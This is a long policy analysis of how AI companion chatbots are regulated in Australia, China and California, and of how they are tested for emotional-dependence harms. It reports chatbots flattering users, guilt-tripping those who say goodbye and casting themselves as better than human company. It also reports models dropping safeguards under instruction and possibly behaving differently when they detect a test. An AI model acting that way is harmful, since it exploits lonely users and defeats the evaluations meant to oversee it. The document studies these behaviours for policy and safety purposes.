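In October 2026, Australia's government chose a narrower restriction when it accepted independent MP Kate Chaney's amendment to its Digital Duty of Care bill. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call" for parliament.

TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'* describes the plan as a ban on chatbots that seek emotional intimacy with their users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the amendment was narrower and covered a chatbot's conduct only if it both imitated emotional closeness and led a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*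 confirms that the amendment would still let children use chatbots. For example, a homework chatbot could comfort a girl about a divorce, but it could not encourage her to rely on it instead of her friends.

TechRadar reports that critics called the bill's system of censorship "Orwellian". The opposition objected that protecting children was no excuse for sweeping powers over lawful speech, news and political debate (Liberal Party of Australia, *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*). These are serious objections to a law that also regulates social media, but they have little bearing on whether a chatbot should encourage a child to depend on it. A more specific weakness of the clause is that an authority may struggle to show that a chatbot fostered dependence "in place of" human relationships if the child was already lonely.

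Parliament passed the bill on November 25 with further amendments. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the maximum penalty rose from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue. The US ambassador, David Brat, had warned that penalties of this size, combined with vaguely defined harms, would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

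### Checking a user's age

Rules that apply only to children require providers to find out who is a child. A provider can check an identity document, estimate age from a face, infer it from how someone uses the product, or rely on a phone or app store that has already verified it. The GUARD Act would allow documents, age information from banks, app stores and operating systems, and other reasonable methods. Typing in a birth date would not be enough by itself. Providers would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the users proved they were adults, and repeat the check periodically.

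Age estimates from faces are commonly off by a few years, so they cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A provider can let fewer minors through by accepting only estimates of 21 or older, but it must then ask many young adults for documents.

Inferring age from behavior also produces errors. If an app has nine million adult users and one million minors, a system that recognizes 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors would miss 100,000 children and restrict 450,000 adults. A third of the people it flags would be adults. OpenAI uses this kind of age prediction and lets people correct a mistake by verifying their age, so some adults have to identify themselves because of how they chat.

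Identity documents are more accurate, but children can borrow them. Chinese apps can check users against a national identity system, yet Just Security reports that minors get around these checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number. Under its privacy policy, Maoxiang, a companion app owned by ByteDance, "may" require age verification. Its restricted mode for minors offers only a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper, but a child could still come to confide in one of these characters.

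Identity checks pose an unusually high privacy risk for users of companions. Someone may have told a companion about an affair or an abusive parent because nobody knew who they were. A leak that connected those conversations to a legal name could do that person serious harm. The GUARD Act would reduce this risk by limiting the personal data that providers collect for age checks. A phone or app store could reduce it further by sending the provider only confirmation that the user is an adult, without a name or birth date.

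Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, proposes avoiding age checks for adults. Parents could set a "child flag" on a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block that content. This is a good option for families that use it, but a child without the flag would count as an adult. New York's 2026 law instead gives the restricted version to anyone whose age the provider has not confirmed. That protects children whose parents never find the setting, but it protects adults' privacy less well than Ambrose's approach.

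A rule that covers everyone avoids this trade-off. If a companion is forbidden to plead with any user who says goodbye, its provider does not need to know whether the user is 15 or 50. Age checks are worthwhile mainly for features that should be available to adults but not to children, such as sexual roleplay.

### Adding vulnerable adults

Some adults need protection as much as teenagers do. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a chatbot, was 76. Just Security cites a survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year. It also says China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, more than half of whom live without their children at home.

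A law could extend its protections for children to vulnerable adults, but someone would have to identify them. Fraser and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on a person's situation and relationships, so it can come and go. A confident 40-year-old woman may be easy to exploit in the month after her husband dies but not a year later. To notice this, a provider would have to monitor her conversations for signs of grief, and a dishonest provider could use the same signs to sell her things. Many adults would also resent a chatbot that classified them as fragile.

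Regulators could avoid labeling individuals by asking who is likely to use the product. A company that advertises a companion to bereaved people should expect grieving users, so an authority could judge its sales tactics by their effect on a grieving person. American consumer law already applies that test to deceptive practices aimed at vulnerable groups. The test works less well for general-purpose chatbots, whose users include nearly everyone, so a ban on the worst tactics for all users is still useful.

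### An adult's right to choose

A strong objection to covering all adults draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. He did not extend this principle to children. On Mill's view, a widower who prefers an AI companion to the local social club is entitled to make that choice, even if his daughter and doctor think it a poor one.

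The widower may also be right. In short trials, companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and the month-long trials found little harm on average. Fraser and colleagues reject the stereotype of companion users as socially deficient. They find that users typically know the companion is not a person, and that companions often add to human relationships during stress or loss instead of replacing them. Someone who is housebound may have no other company in the evening, and a therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* suggests that banning companions could make loneliness worse.

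People are free to make other choices that outsiders think unwise, such as staying in an unhappy marriage or spending every weekend on video games. A regulator would probably have to read an adult's conversations with a companion to judge whether the attachment was healthy, and that would be a serious intrusion. Officials may also judge relationships harshly just because they are unfamiliar.

All this gives adults a strong claim to affectionate, romantic and even sexual companions, but it does not entitle providers to manipulate their users. When the widower says goodnight, he has chosen to end the conversation. A companion that makes him feel guilty for leaving puts pressure on him to reverse that choice, so banning the tactic protects his autonomy.

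The harder case is a man who is dependent, knows it and wants to continue. Mill thought it legitimate to warn people of a danger that they then choose to accept. A provider could likewise warn the man and offer to help him cut down, but a rule should not force the provider to cut him off. Just Security goes further, arguing that no product should be "designed to wholly replace" human relationships. Companies should not push people to replace their relationships, but some adults with few good ones may want a replacement.

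### When a companion disappears

In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic roleplay. Some users who had thought of their companions as partners for months or years said they were suddenly cold or no longer the same character. Moderators of a large Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide prevention resources. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

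Fraser and colleagues describe a similar backlash after OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional, and they count users' sense of loss as a secondary harm. People who had never wanted erotic roleplay could suffer too, since changing a model can alter how a companion talks about everything.

The closures in China affected far larger services. In March 2026, the chatbot Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and its rival Qwen about 166 million, although only some of them had built characters. Both services gave ten days' notice before closing their customized characters on July 15, the day China's new rule took effect. On the social platform Rednote, people mourned characters they had modeled on dead relatives or partners and trained over years to speak like them. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Some parents of small children were relieved.

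Someone who loses a character modeled on her mother may feel that her mother has died again. This is a reason to regulate such products before millions of people use them, and to take care when regulating those that are already popular. The Chinese rule restricted certain practices but did not order these closures; the companies chose to remove the characters entirely. The government had published the rule in April, so the companies could have given users much more than ten days' warning. Smaller apps kept running, and users who moved to them may have had weaker protection than before.

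Fraser and colleagues argue that providers and regulators should introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice. A notice period gives people time to say goodbye, save what matters to them and find other support. The right length is unclear, and a long countdown could prolong distress, but two or three months would be a reasonable starting point for a companion that people have used for years. A provider that closes a companion should also have to refund unused subscriptions and stop selling new ones. Otherwise it could profit from the closure by having the companion beg users to pay for another month.

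Some features are too dangerous to keep for that long. If a character is encouraging users to harm themselves, the provider should stop it the same day and offer those users help. The provider could still let people read their old conversations, since the danger comes from new replies.

The GUARD Act's freeze could cause this kind of sudden loss. A 16-year-old would lose her companion on the day the law took effect, and so would an adult who could not yet prove his age. Lawmakers could require earlier notice and let minors download their conversations before the freeze.

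Data export is cheap and worth requiring, but it restores only part of what people lose. A downloaded archive preserves what the companion wrote, but the character also depends on the model, its instructions and its memory of the user. If the export included the character's description and memories in a standard format, another app might be able to recreate something similar. That would help users leave a manipulative provider and reduce the provider's power over those who are attached. But it could also move a dependent person's most private information to a worse company, so the user should decide whether to transfer it and be able to leave parts out.

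### From locks and blocks to a duty of care

Fraser and colleagues call age gates "locks" and limits on harmful content "blocks". They support both but consider them insufficient, because much of the harm from companions develops slowly in private conversations. Rules should therefore also address the user's relationship with the companion and make the provider accountable for it.

They find parts of this approach in existing systems. OpenAI's safety measures cover emotional reliance as well as suicide, and ChatGPT can move a severely distressed user to a less emotive model. But OpenAI enforces these measures itself, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Australia's online safety code, which predates the new Act, has much stronger accountability. Providers must assess risks, handle complaints, report every year and employ safety staff, with penalties of nearly 50 million Australian dollars.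 However, the code does little about unhealthy relationships. The paper discloses that Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the code's regulator, which may bear on its praise for the code.

Fraser and colleagues propose filling the gap with an open-ended duty of care. Providers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, not just follow a checklist. The researchers argue that companies that profit from people's reliance should owe them something in return, as the law already requires in other unequal relationships.

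This duty would cover the homework helper without a dispute over whether it is a companion. If the provider's records showed that pupils often confided in the chatbot late at night, the provider would have to consider giving it a less intimate tone or having it do more to encourage pupils to talk to other people. But providers would object that they could not know in advance what the duty required. Fraser and colleagues accept that the same pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care into a set of fairly specific rules. The duty also creates a privacy problem, because a provider that must look after each relationship has a reason to watch it closely. Aggregate records and studies of volunteers would often be enough, and a law should favour their use.

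Australia's new Act has the name that Fraser and colleagues wanted but seems narrower than their proposal. Its general duty covers seriously harmful material and conduct, which may not include an adult's gradual dependence on a companion. So (2026) reports in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* that the law exempts low-risk small businesses. The communications minister's example was a café's website. A companion app company with five employees should not be exempt just because it is small.

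Ambrose would give parents most of the responsibility. Besides the child flag, the ITIF report recommends parental controls over privacy, content and time spent, and narrow safeguards such as disclosure of paid content and rules for conversations about suicide. It opposes age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for minors and legal time limits. This approach respects differences between families and would leave most adults alone.

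Even so, some digital rights advocates criticize mandatory parental controls. Ambrose partly supports the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the bill would impose a single approach to parenting. Controls also depend on parents who know what their child is using and whom the child can safely tell. A time limit does not stop a companion from making the child feel guilty before the time runs out.

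## How could a product be tested for these harms before release?

A provider can find out in an afternoon whether its companion pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, by examining what it writes. Finding out whether the companion makes people dependent requires studying what happens to its users, which could take a year and tens of thousands of people. Providers need both kinds of test, because a companion could pass every test of its wording and still become the only one a lonely user talks to.

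### Scripted prompts

The cheapest method is to send a model a fixed list of messages and score its replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses a list of 368 messages. The researchers used 53 detailed Reddit posts about people's attachment to AI to identify types of behavior, such as giving the AI a name or preferring it to people. They then had three open models write messages of each type. In one, the user tells the model, "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me."

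Another language model then rated each reply for traits that encourage companionship, including flattery, humanlike claims and attempts to prolong the chat, and for traits that set limits, such as suggesting a friend or therapist. All four models in the study encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to refuse a human role when users spoke of love or friendship, but among the least likely to set limits when they disclosed problems such as grief or loneliness. Newer models have replaced all four, but the pattern is still a reason to score replies to vulnerable users separately, since a good average score can hide poor replies to them.

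Some of INTIMA's categories come from DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark with 660 prompts. It tests for six dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. One of the six is trying to keep the user talking.

HumaneBench also varies the model's instructions. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, its creators gave 15 models 800 prompts about topics such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, reports that most of the models behaved safely by default. Digital Watch reports that many scored higher when told to put humane principles first, but most became harmful when told to disregard them, and only four kept their safeguards under pressure. This matters for companions because a provider writes its own instructions to create a persona. A model that does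 well under its maker's default settings may do badly when playing a possessive boyfriend, so the provider has to test the finished character.

A test with one message and one reply also leaves out everything the user said before. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) reran INTIMA and two other tests with simulated users who sent equally personal messages after different conversations. Some had made only small talk until then, while others had already confided their fears. The models' replies differed, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. The differences grew with the amount of deep disclosure, and most were still detectable after four turns of lighter conversation. A model's score in a fresh chat may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves after a user has confided in it at length.

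### Simulated users

Researchers test longer conversations by having a second language model play the user and reply to the model being tested. In Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech, the simulated user is a trusting "seeker" who has 30 conversations of 20 turns each with the model. GPT-5 scores every reply for behaviors such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and pushing back. When the test appeared in the summer of 2025, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored above 86 points, while a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4 (The Decoder).

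The choice of simulated people can change the result. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated people. A provider should therefore test its product with many of them, including a bored teenager, a recent widow and someone trying to cut down.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. The simulated users, who were teenagers or adults, had hidden instructions to push the model toward a failure and to change tactics if it resisted.

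One part of ImpactBench covers 12 harmful behaviors related to emotional dependence, such as expressing love for the user, claiming to be permanent and encouraging secrecy from parents. On average, the models avoided the behavior being tested in only 35% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at about 60%.

These are stress tests, so they do not show how often the behaviors occur in ordinary use. The samples for any one model or age group are also small. Claude Sonnet 5 passed in 43 of 72 conversations, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 71%. The models showed the desirable behaviors in 58.9% of conversations with teenagers and 66.7% of those with adults, a difference of seven conversations with 90 in each group.

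Long conversations can reveal failures that a single prompt would miss. In one, a simulated user complained that their sister had given them unwanted advice when they shared their worries about work. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user kept comparing the two, it described itself as a better outlet than a "flawed human conversation".

*CompanionBench* (2026) warns that when a single AI model acts as judge, its preference for its own model family can distort a ranking. OpenAI models judged both Spiral-Bench and ImpactBench, and OpenAI models came first in both. This does not prove bias, and Claude Sonnet 5 still led on avoiding the dependence behaviors, but using judges from several companies would be a simple precaution.

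### The model and the product

Most researchers test models through an API, the interface that lets software send a model messages directly. Ordinary users talk to an app, which may add its own instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Research assistants copied every message in the ChatGPT conversations across by hand.

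GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more in the app. A provider therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. In a second test of the same API model two months later, its behavior had reversed. Because results can go out of date without any announced change, a provider that builds on another company's model needs to repeat its tests regularly.

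Another approach tests models on real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave each model a transcript up to a certain message and had it write the next reply. Every model they tested behaved better than the chatbots in the original conversations, but each still showed some of the harmful behaviors.

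The replay returns to the original transcript after each reply, so it doesn't test how a model responds to the results of its own earlier answers. GPT-4o did much better in the replay than in the original chats, most of which it had produced. Some improvement was to be expected because the researchers had deliberately selected harmful conversations. But the replay lacked the original product's memory and hidden instructions, so it may underestimate the harm.

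### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that the user is simulated. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine how often this happened in ImpactBench. They wrote instructions to make the simulated users less obvious and searched the transcripts for leaked instructions, but their reviewers still rated about a fifth of the sampled conversations unrealistic, and a model might notice the same flaws.

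If a model detects signs that it is being tested, its score could be biased in either direction. It might behave unusually well, or it might play along with a dramatic scenario because no real person seems to be at risk. Replaying real transcripts reduces the problem, and so does testing through ordinary accounts, as Kirgis and colleagues did. The most useful check is to compare test results with real conversations after release, since the scores are of little use if a companion is clingier with real users than with simulated ones.

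### Expert review

Clinicians can write realistic scenarios and notice problems that nobody listed in advance. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the AI models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. They did worse on a separate test about eating disorders, where users might present their symptoms as dieting or discipline.

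Experts also disagree with each other. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies in 2025, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 71% to 77% of cases. For ImpactBench, 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations. The automated judge matched their majority verdict 83.3% of the time, but on one criterion, pairs of experts agreed only 44% of the time.

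Experts are too expensive to read everything, but they could write the hard cases and check a sample of the automated verdicts. Like the automated judge, they assess the reply and not its effect on the user. A clinician might approve of every message in a warm, sensible conversation without knowing that the user has one like it six times a day.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI combines several of these methods. Its published behavior rules, the Model Spec, require its models to support and respect users' real-world relationships. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. If a user says they prefer talking to an AI, ChatGPT should encourage them to connect with people. For teenagers, OpenAI also trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

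OpenAI tests these rules with simulated users who try to provoke failures over long conversations. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the emotional reliance test followed the rules, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, but it did find a significant decline in the self-harm test, from 96.7% to 90.1%.

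High percentages can be misleading here because OpenAI counts individual replies. If failures were independent, a model that followed the rules in 96.1% of replies would break them at least once in 55% of 20-reply conversations, and one that followed them in 98.9% of replies would do so in 20%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Still, a provider should also report results for whole conversations, because that is how people use the product.

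OpenAI released the update anyway, because an experiment with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so they may exaggerate a weakness that rarely matters, but an experiment with real users can easily miss a rare failure.

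Spoken conversation needs its own tests. On a set of difficult prompts about emotional reliance, the voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor (OpenAI). In all these cases, OpenAI writes the rules, designs the test and grades the answers. Its scores would be more informative if it said beforehand which result would stop a release.

### What counts as a case of dependence?

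To measure effects on people, a provider has to decide what dependence looks like, and there is no agreed score above which someone counts as dependent. In the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier, Fang and colleagues adapted a nine-item questionnaire about emotional dependence on other people and used a separate scale for problematic use of ChatGPT. In 2025 the psychologists Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio proposed a scale of attachment to AI, which measures how much reassurance people want from it and how uncomfortable they are with closeness.

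Individual accounts show why a cutoff is hard to set. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant missed the poems and flowers that a companion used to send, and another felt sad about confiding in an AI for lack of anyone else. The first participant might be dependent, but the second might just be lonely, and the AI might be helping.

A provider could measure the two parts of dependence separately by asking people whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they have lost sleep, friendships or work because of their use. It should choose the cutoff before the trial starts and publish the results for a stricter and a looser one as well. Otherwise it could pick whichever cutoff made the product look safe.

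OpenAI uses its own threshold, which is signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages indicated potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues note that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautions that the estimate could change substantially and that its detection system produces false positives. The estimate also measures apparent attachment, which is not the same as dependence.

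### How many people does a trial need?

A randomized trial could assign volunteers to use the new companion, a more responsibly designed one, or none. These three groups would allow both of the comparisons that Knox and colleagues use to define harm. Researchers could draw what they measure from the same paper's list of basic harms, including emotional wellbeing, autonomy, the quality of human relationships, and lost time or money. To measure autonomy, for example, they could ask people each morning how long they want to spend with the companion and compare the answer with how long they stay.

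Such a trial can detect common effects with a manageable number of people, but rare harms are much harder to find. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance of finding no case among n users is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A provider that follows 2,000 users and finds no case can therefore exclude a rate of 0.15% or higher with 95% confidence.

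Even a fairly safe product would often fail this test. If the true rate were 0.05%, a third of OpenAI's figure, a trial of 2,000 people would include at least one case 63% of the time. A single case also would not show that the product caused it, so the provider needs a comparison group.

Suppose 0.15% of people using the old version become heavily attached, and the new version doubles the rate to 0.30%. The provider would need to test each version on about 15,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would expect about 24 cases with the old version and 47 with the new one.

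This assumes that the provider identifies every case correctly. If it instead used an automated detector that caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, most of its flags would be false alarms, and the doubling would raise the flagged share only from about 1.12% to 1.24%. The trial would then need about 130,000 people in each group. Having clinicians check the flagged cases would bring that number back down, but they would have to read those people's conversations, ideally with consent.

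| What the provider wants to know | Users needed |
|---|---|
| Is the rate of a harm below 0.15%? | About 2,000, with no cases |
| Has the rate doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%? | About 15,700 per group |
| The same, with the imperfect detector | About 130,000 per group |
| Do 25% of users stay longer than they planned, instead of 20%? | About 1,100 per group |
| Has average loneliness risen by a tenth of a standard deviation? | About 1,600 per group |

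A companion app with 5,000 users cannot run a trial of 31,400 people, so a requirement to rule out a doubling of a rare harm would exclude every small provider, however good its product. A small provider could reasonably run the scripted and simulated tests, then a trial of a common outcome, such as users staying on the app longer than they planned. Several small providers could also pool their users in one trial run by an outside group, if their products were similar enough to compare.

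### Harms that take months

A short trial can miss harms that develop slowly, even if it has many participants. Two thousand people followed for four weeks provide only about 154 years of combined use. If none becomes dependent, the true rate could still be almost 2% a year, and that assumes the risk is the same every week. If dependence usually begins after six months, a four-week trial could find no cases even with a million participants.

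OpenAI's 0.15% is a poor benchmark for new users for the same reason. It covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, including people who had been confiding in it for a year. A trial of newcomers may find fewer cases simply because they have just started.

A provider could shorten a trial by looking for early signs, such as failed attempts to cut down or canceled plans with friends, but researchers would first have to show that these signs predict later dependence. The provider could also keep following its first users for a year or more after release, including those who stop using the product, since it may have harmed some of them.

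Automated monitoring faces a similar difficulty. OpenAI says that recognizing risks that emerge only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. Its work on connecting signals of such risks focused on self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

### Staged release

A staged release gives the product to a small share of users first and expands only if the results are acceptable. It tests the finished product on real people in ordinary life, so it can reveal more than any earlier method. It also exposes those people to any harms the earlier tests missed. A provider should therefore use it after the other tests and tell the first users that they are taking part in a test.

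The provider needs to write a stopping rule in advance, specifying which result will halt the release. If the provider knows that 0.15% of comparable users normally show heightened attachment, it would expect about 15 cases among the first 10,000 users and might decide to pause at 24. That rule would halt a harmless update only about 2% of the time and would catch a doubling of the rate almost 90% of the time. The rule requires fewer users than a two-group trial because the provider already knows the normal rate, but the result could be misleading if the first users were unusually lonely or enthusiastic.

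Checking the results repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. A provider that checks five times, each at the usual 5% significance level, will see an apparent problem about 14% of the time even if nothing has changed. It can set a stricter level for each check or accept more false alarms. With a product that may harm people, pausing unnecessarily for a week is usually a smaller mistake than missing a real problem.

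A release rule based only on user satisfaction or daily use would have allowed OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. A better rule for a companion would be based on manipulative replies when users say goodbye, users' failed attempts to cut down their use, and complaints from users or their families. Someone who is not responsible for the product's growth should have the authority to apply it.

Each stage should be long enough to reveal problems, but users may become attached in the meantime. People who might be disappointed to lose a companion after two weeks could grieve for it after a year. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping the early groups small and testing one at a time the features most likely to create attachment, such as lasting characters and unprompted messages.

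## What could be required before a product is launched or grows?

China requires providers to assess an AI companion's safety before launching it, and California will require this from July 2027 for companions that children can use. In both places, providers do the assessment themselves, and neither law expressly requires a regulator's approval before launch. A policy brief for the Brookings Institution proposes making companies prove a companion is safe before they sell it, as drug companies must, and letting a regulator recall it afterward.

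### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with four other agencies on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, educational tools and research tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The law firm thinks the Measures probably don't apply to companies that serve Chinese users from abroad, because the text doesn't mention those companies, while China's general rules on generative AI do.

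Article 8 forbids providers to use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. It also forbids catering excessively to users in ways that make them dependent or damage their real relationships. Both bans protect adults as well as children and, unlike the EU's AI Act, neither requires proof of significant harm. English summaries differ on whether a provider must cause both dependence and damaged relationships to break the second ban. Latham & Watkins' wording seems to require both, while Just Security treats either as enough. Only the broader reading might protect a man who lies awake whenever the app is offline but still sees his friends.

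The same article bans content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" or violates "socialist core values". The same regulator therefore oversees both a companion's political content and whether it encourages emotional dependence. Another country could copy the assessments without the censorship, but it would have to limit by law what the regulator may ask about.

Providers must tell everyone that they are talking to AI. According to Just Security, they must also remind every user to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and prominently warn anyone who shows signs of overdependence. Latham & Watkins describes the two-hour reminder as required only for users who show those signs, which would protect fewer people and mean the provider had to detect dependence first. When someone's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or an emergency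 contact.

Article 19 comes closest to solving the problem of manipulative farewells. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice command or keyword, and may not continue the interaction to hold the user back. This covers the "one more thing" reply as well as guilt trips, and it applies to adults, whom the American state lists leave out. It's less clear that "goodnight" counts as asking to leave. A provider could make its app recognize only the word "exit", so the regulator should say that an ordinary goodbye is enough.

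### What triggers a Chinese assessment?

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and file a report with the provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion or adds companion features to an existing service. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, if the service may threaten national security or the public interest, or if it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Regulators can add other triggers.

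The user thresholds are useful because an assessment at launch can contain very little evidence about real use. By the time an app has 100,000 monthly users, the provider can see how long people stay and whether they are mostly teenagers or pensioners. Thresholds are also easy to apply. Han Kun (2025), a Chinese law firm, reviewed a draft with the same triggers and found the user numbers clear, but thought "major change" left room for interpretation.

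The assessment covers eight areas, according to Just Security:

- safety measures
- the handling of training data
- the detection of users in crisis and the response to them
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service
- the protection of minors and older people
- complaints and appeals
- the correction of safety problems found earlier
- anything else regulators consider important

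Emotional dependence is not among these, although Article 8 forbids providers from inducing it. Just Security notes that dependence comes up only indirectly, for instance through the figures on time spent. Those figures could easily mislead, since an average of 40 minutes a day might mean that nine users in ten chat for 18 minutes and the tenth for four hours. The report should also include how many users have tried and failed to cut down.

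Provincial regulators review the reports in writing once a year. If a provider has skipped an assessment, regulators can order one and inspect the provider's premises. Before listing a companion, app stores must check that its provider has completed the assessment and filing. They can also suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. These checks don't cover companions that people use through a website. Losing its place in the app stores would probably worry a provider more than the fines, which are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has died. Regulators can also shut a service down.

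Some Chinese scholars find the system incomplete. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, the center's deputy secretary-general, says that the principles still need to be translated into practical, auditable product designs. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 want regulation to move beyond formal compliance. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), they call for rules that take a user's mental condition into account and for risk evaluation in advance, even though the existing rule already requires an advance assessment.

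China has a separate system of ethics reviews, in force since March 2026. According to Han Kun (2026), outside experts must examine certain systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions. Some companions might therefore get an independent review, but a provider can skip the expert review if it has already made a filing that included an ethics review.

### California's SB 1119

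SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, became law on September 10, 2026. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version, traces the bill to a ballot measure on chatbots and children that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064. They dropped the measure when other groups objected to bypassing the legislature, and lawmakers built on its framework.

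The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines a companion as broadly as SB 243 does, so it probably covers many general-purpose chatbots. From July 1, 2027, a provider that admits children must complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. A provider that excludes children must instead check ages and publish how it does so. The law therefore doesn't require any provider to assess a companion's effects on adults.

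The provider must evaluate four kinds of harm to children: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. Dependence isn't on the list, so the provider must evaluate it only if it leads to one of these harms. The psychological harm must also be harm to "a reasonable child". A provider might take that to mean a fairly resilient child, although lonely or depressed children are among those it most needs to study.

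The assessment must summarize the results and describe the methods, including any public benchmarks used. A provider that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. This is sensible because fixed lists of prompts can miss failures in long conversations. But the law doesn't require a trial with people or set a score that a companion must reach. The provider must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and can then release the product.

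Lawmakers removed some of the most useful requirements during the summer. The July version required providers to assess how likely each harm was, how risks differed by age, and what data from actual use showed, but the final law doesn't mention any of these.

SB 1119 also requires providers to build in specific protections. By default, a child's companion can't carry memory between conversations or send push notifications, and use stops after an hour in one session or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although the memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and over. Providers must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behavior, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The list includes flattery only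 if it is "disproportionate to the context", so an AI maths tutor could tell a pupil that she did well, which would be risky under New York's wording. The list also gives assessors specific behaviors to test for.

### Who audits, and who sees the results?

Large providers will also need an independent audit. Companions already on the market must have one by January 1, 2029, and those launched after that date need one before release. Audits then follow every two years. A provider also needs one before any substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

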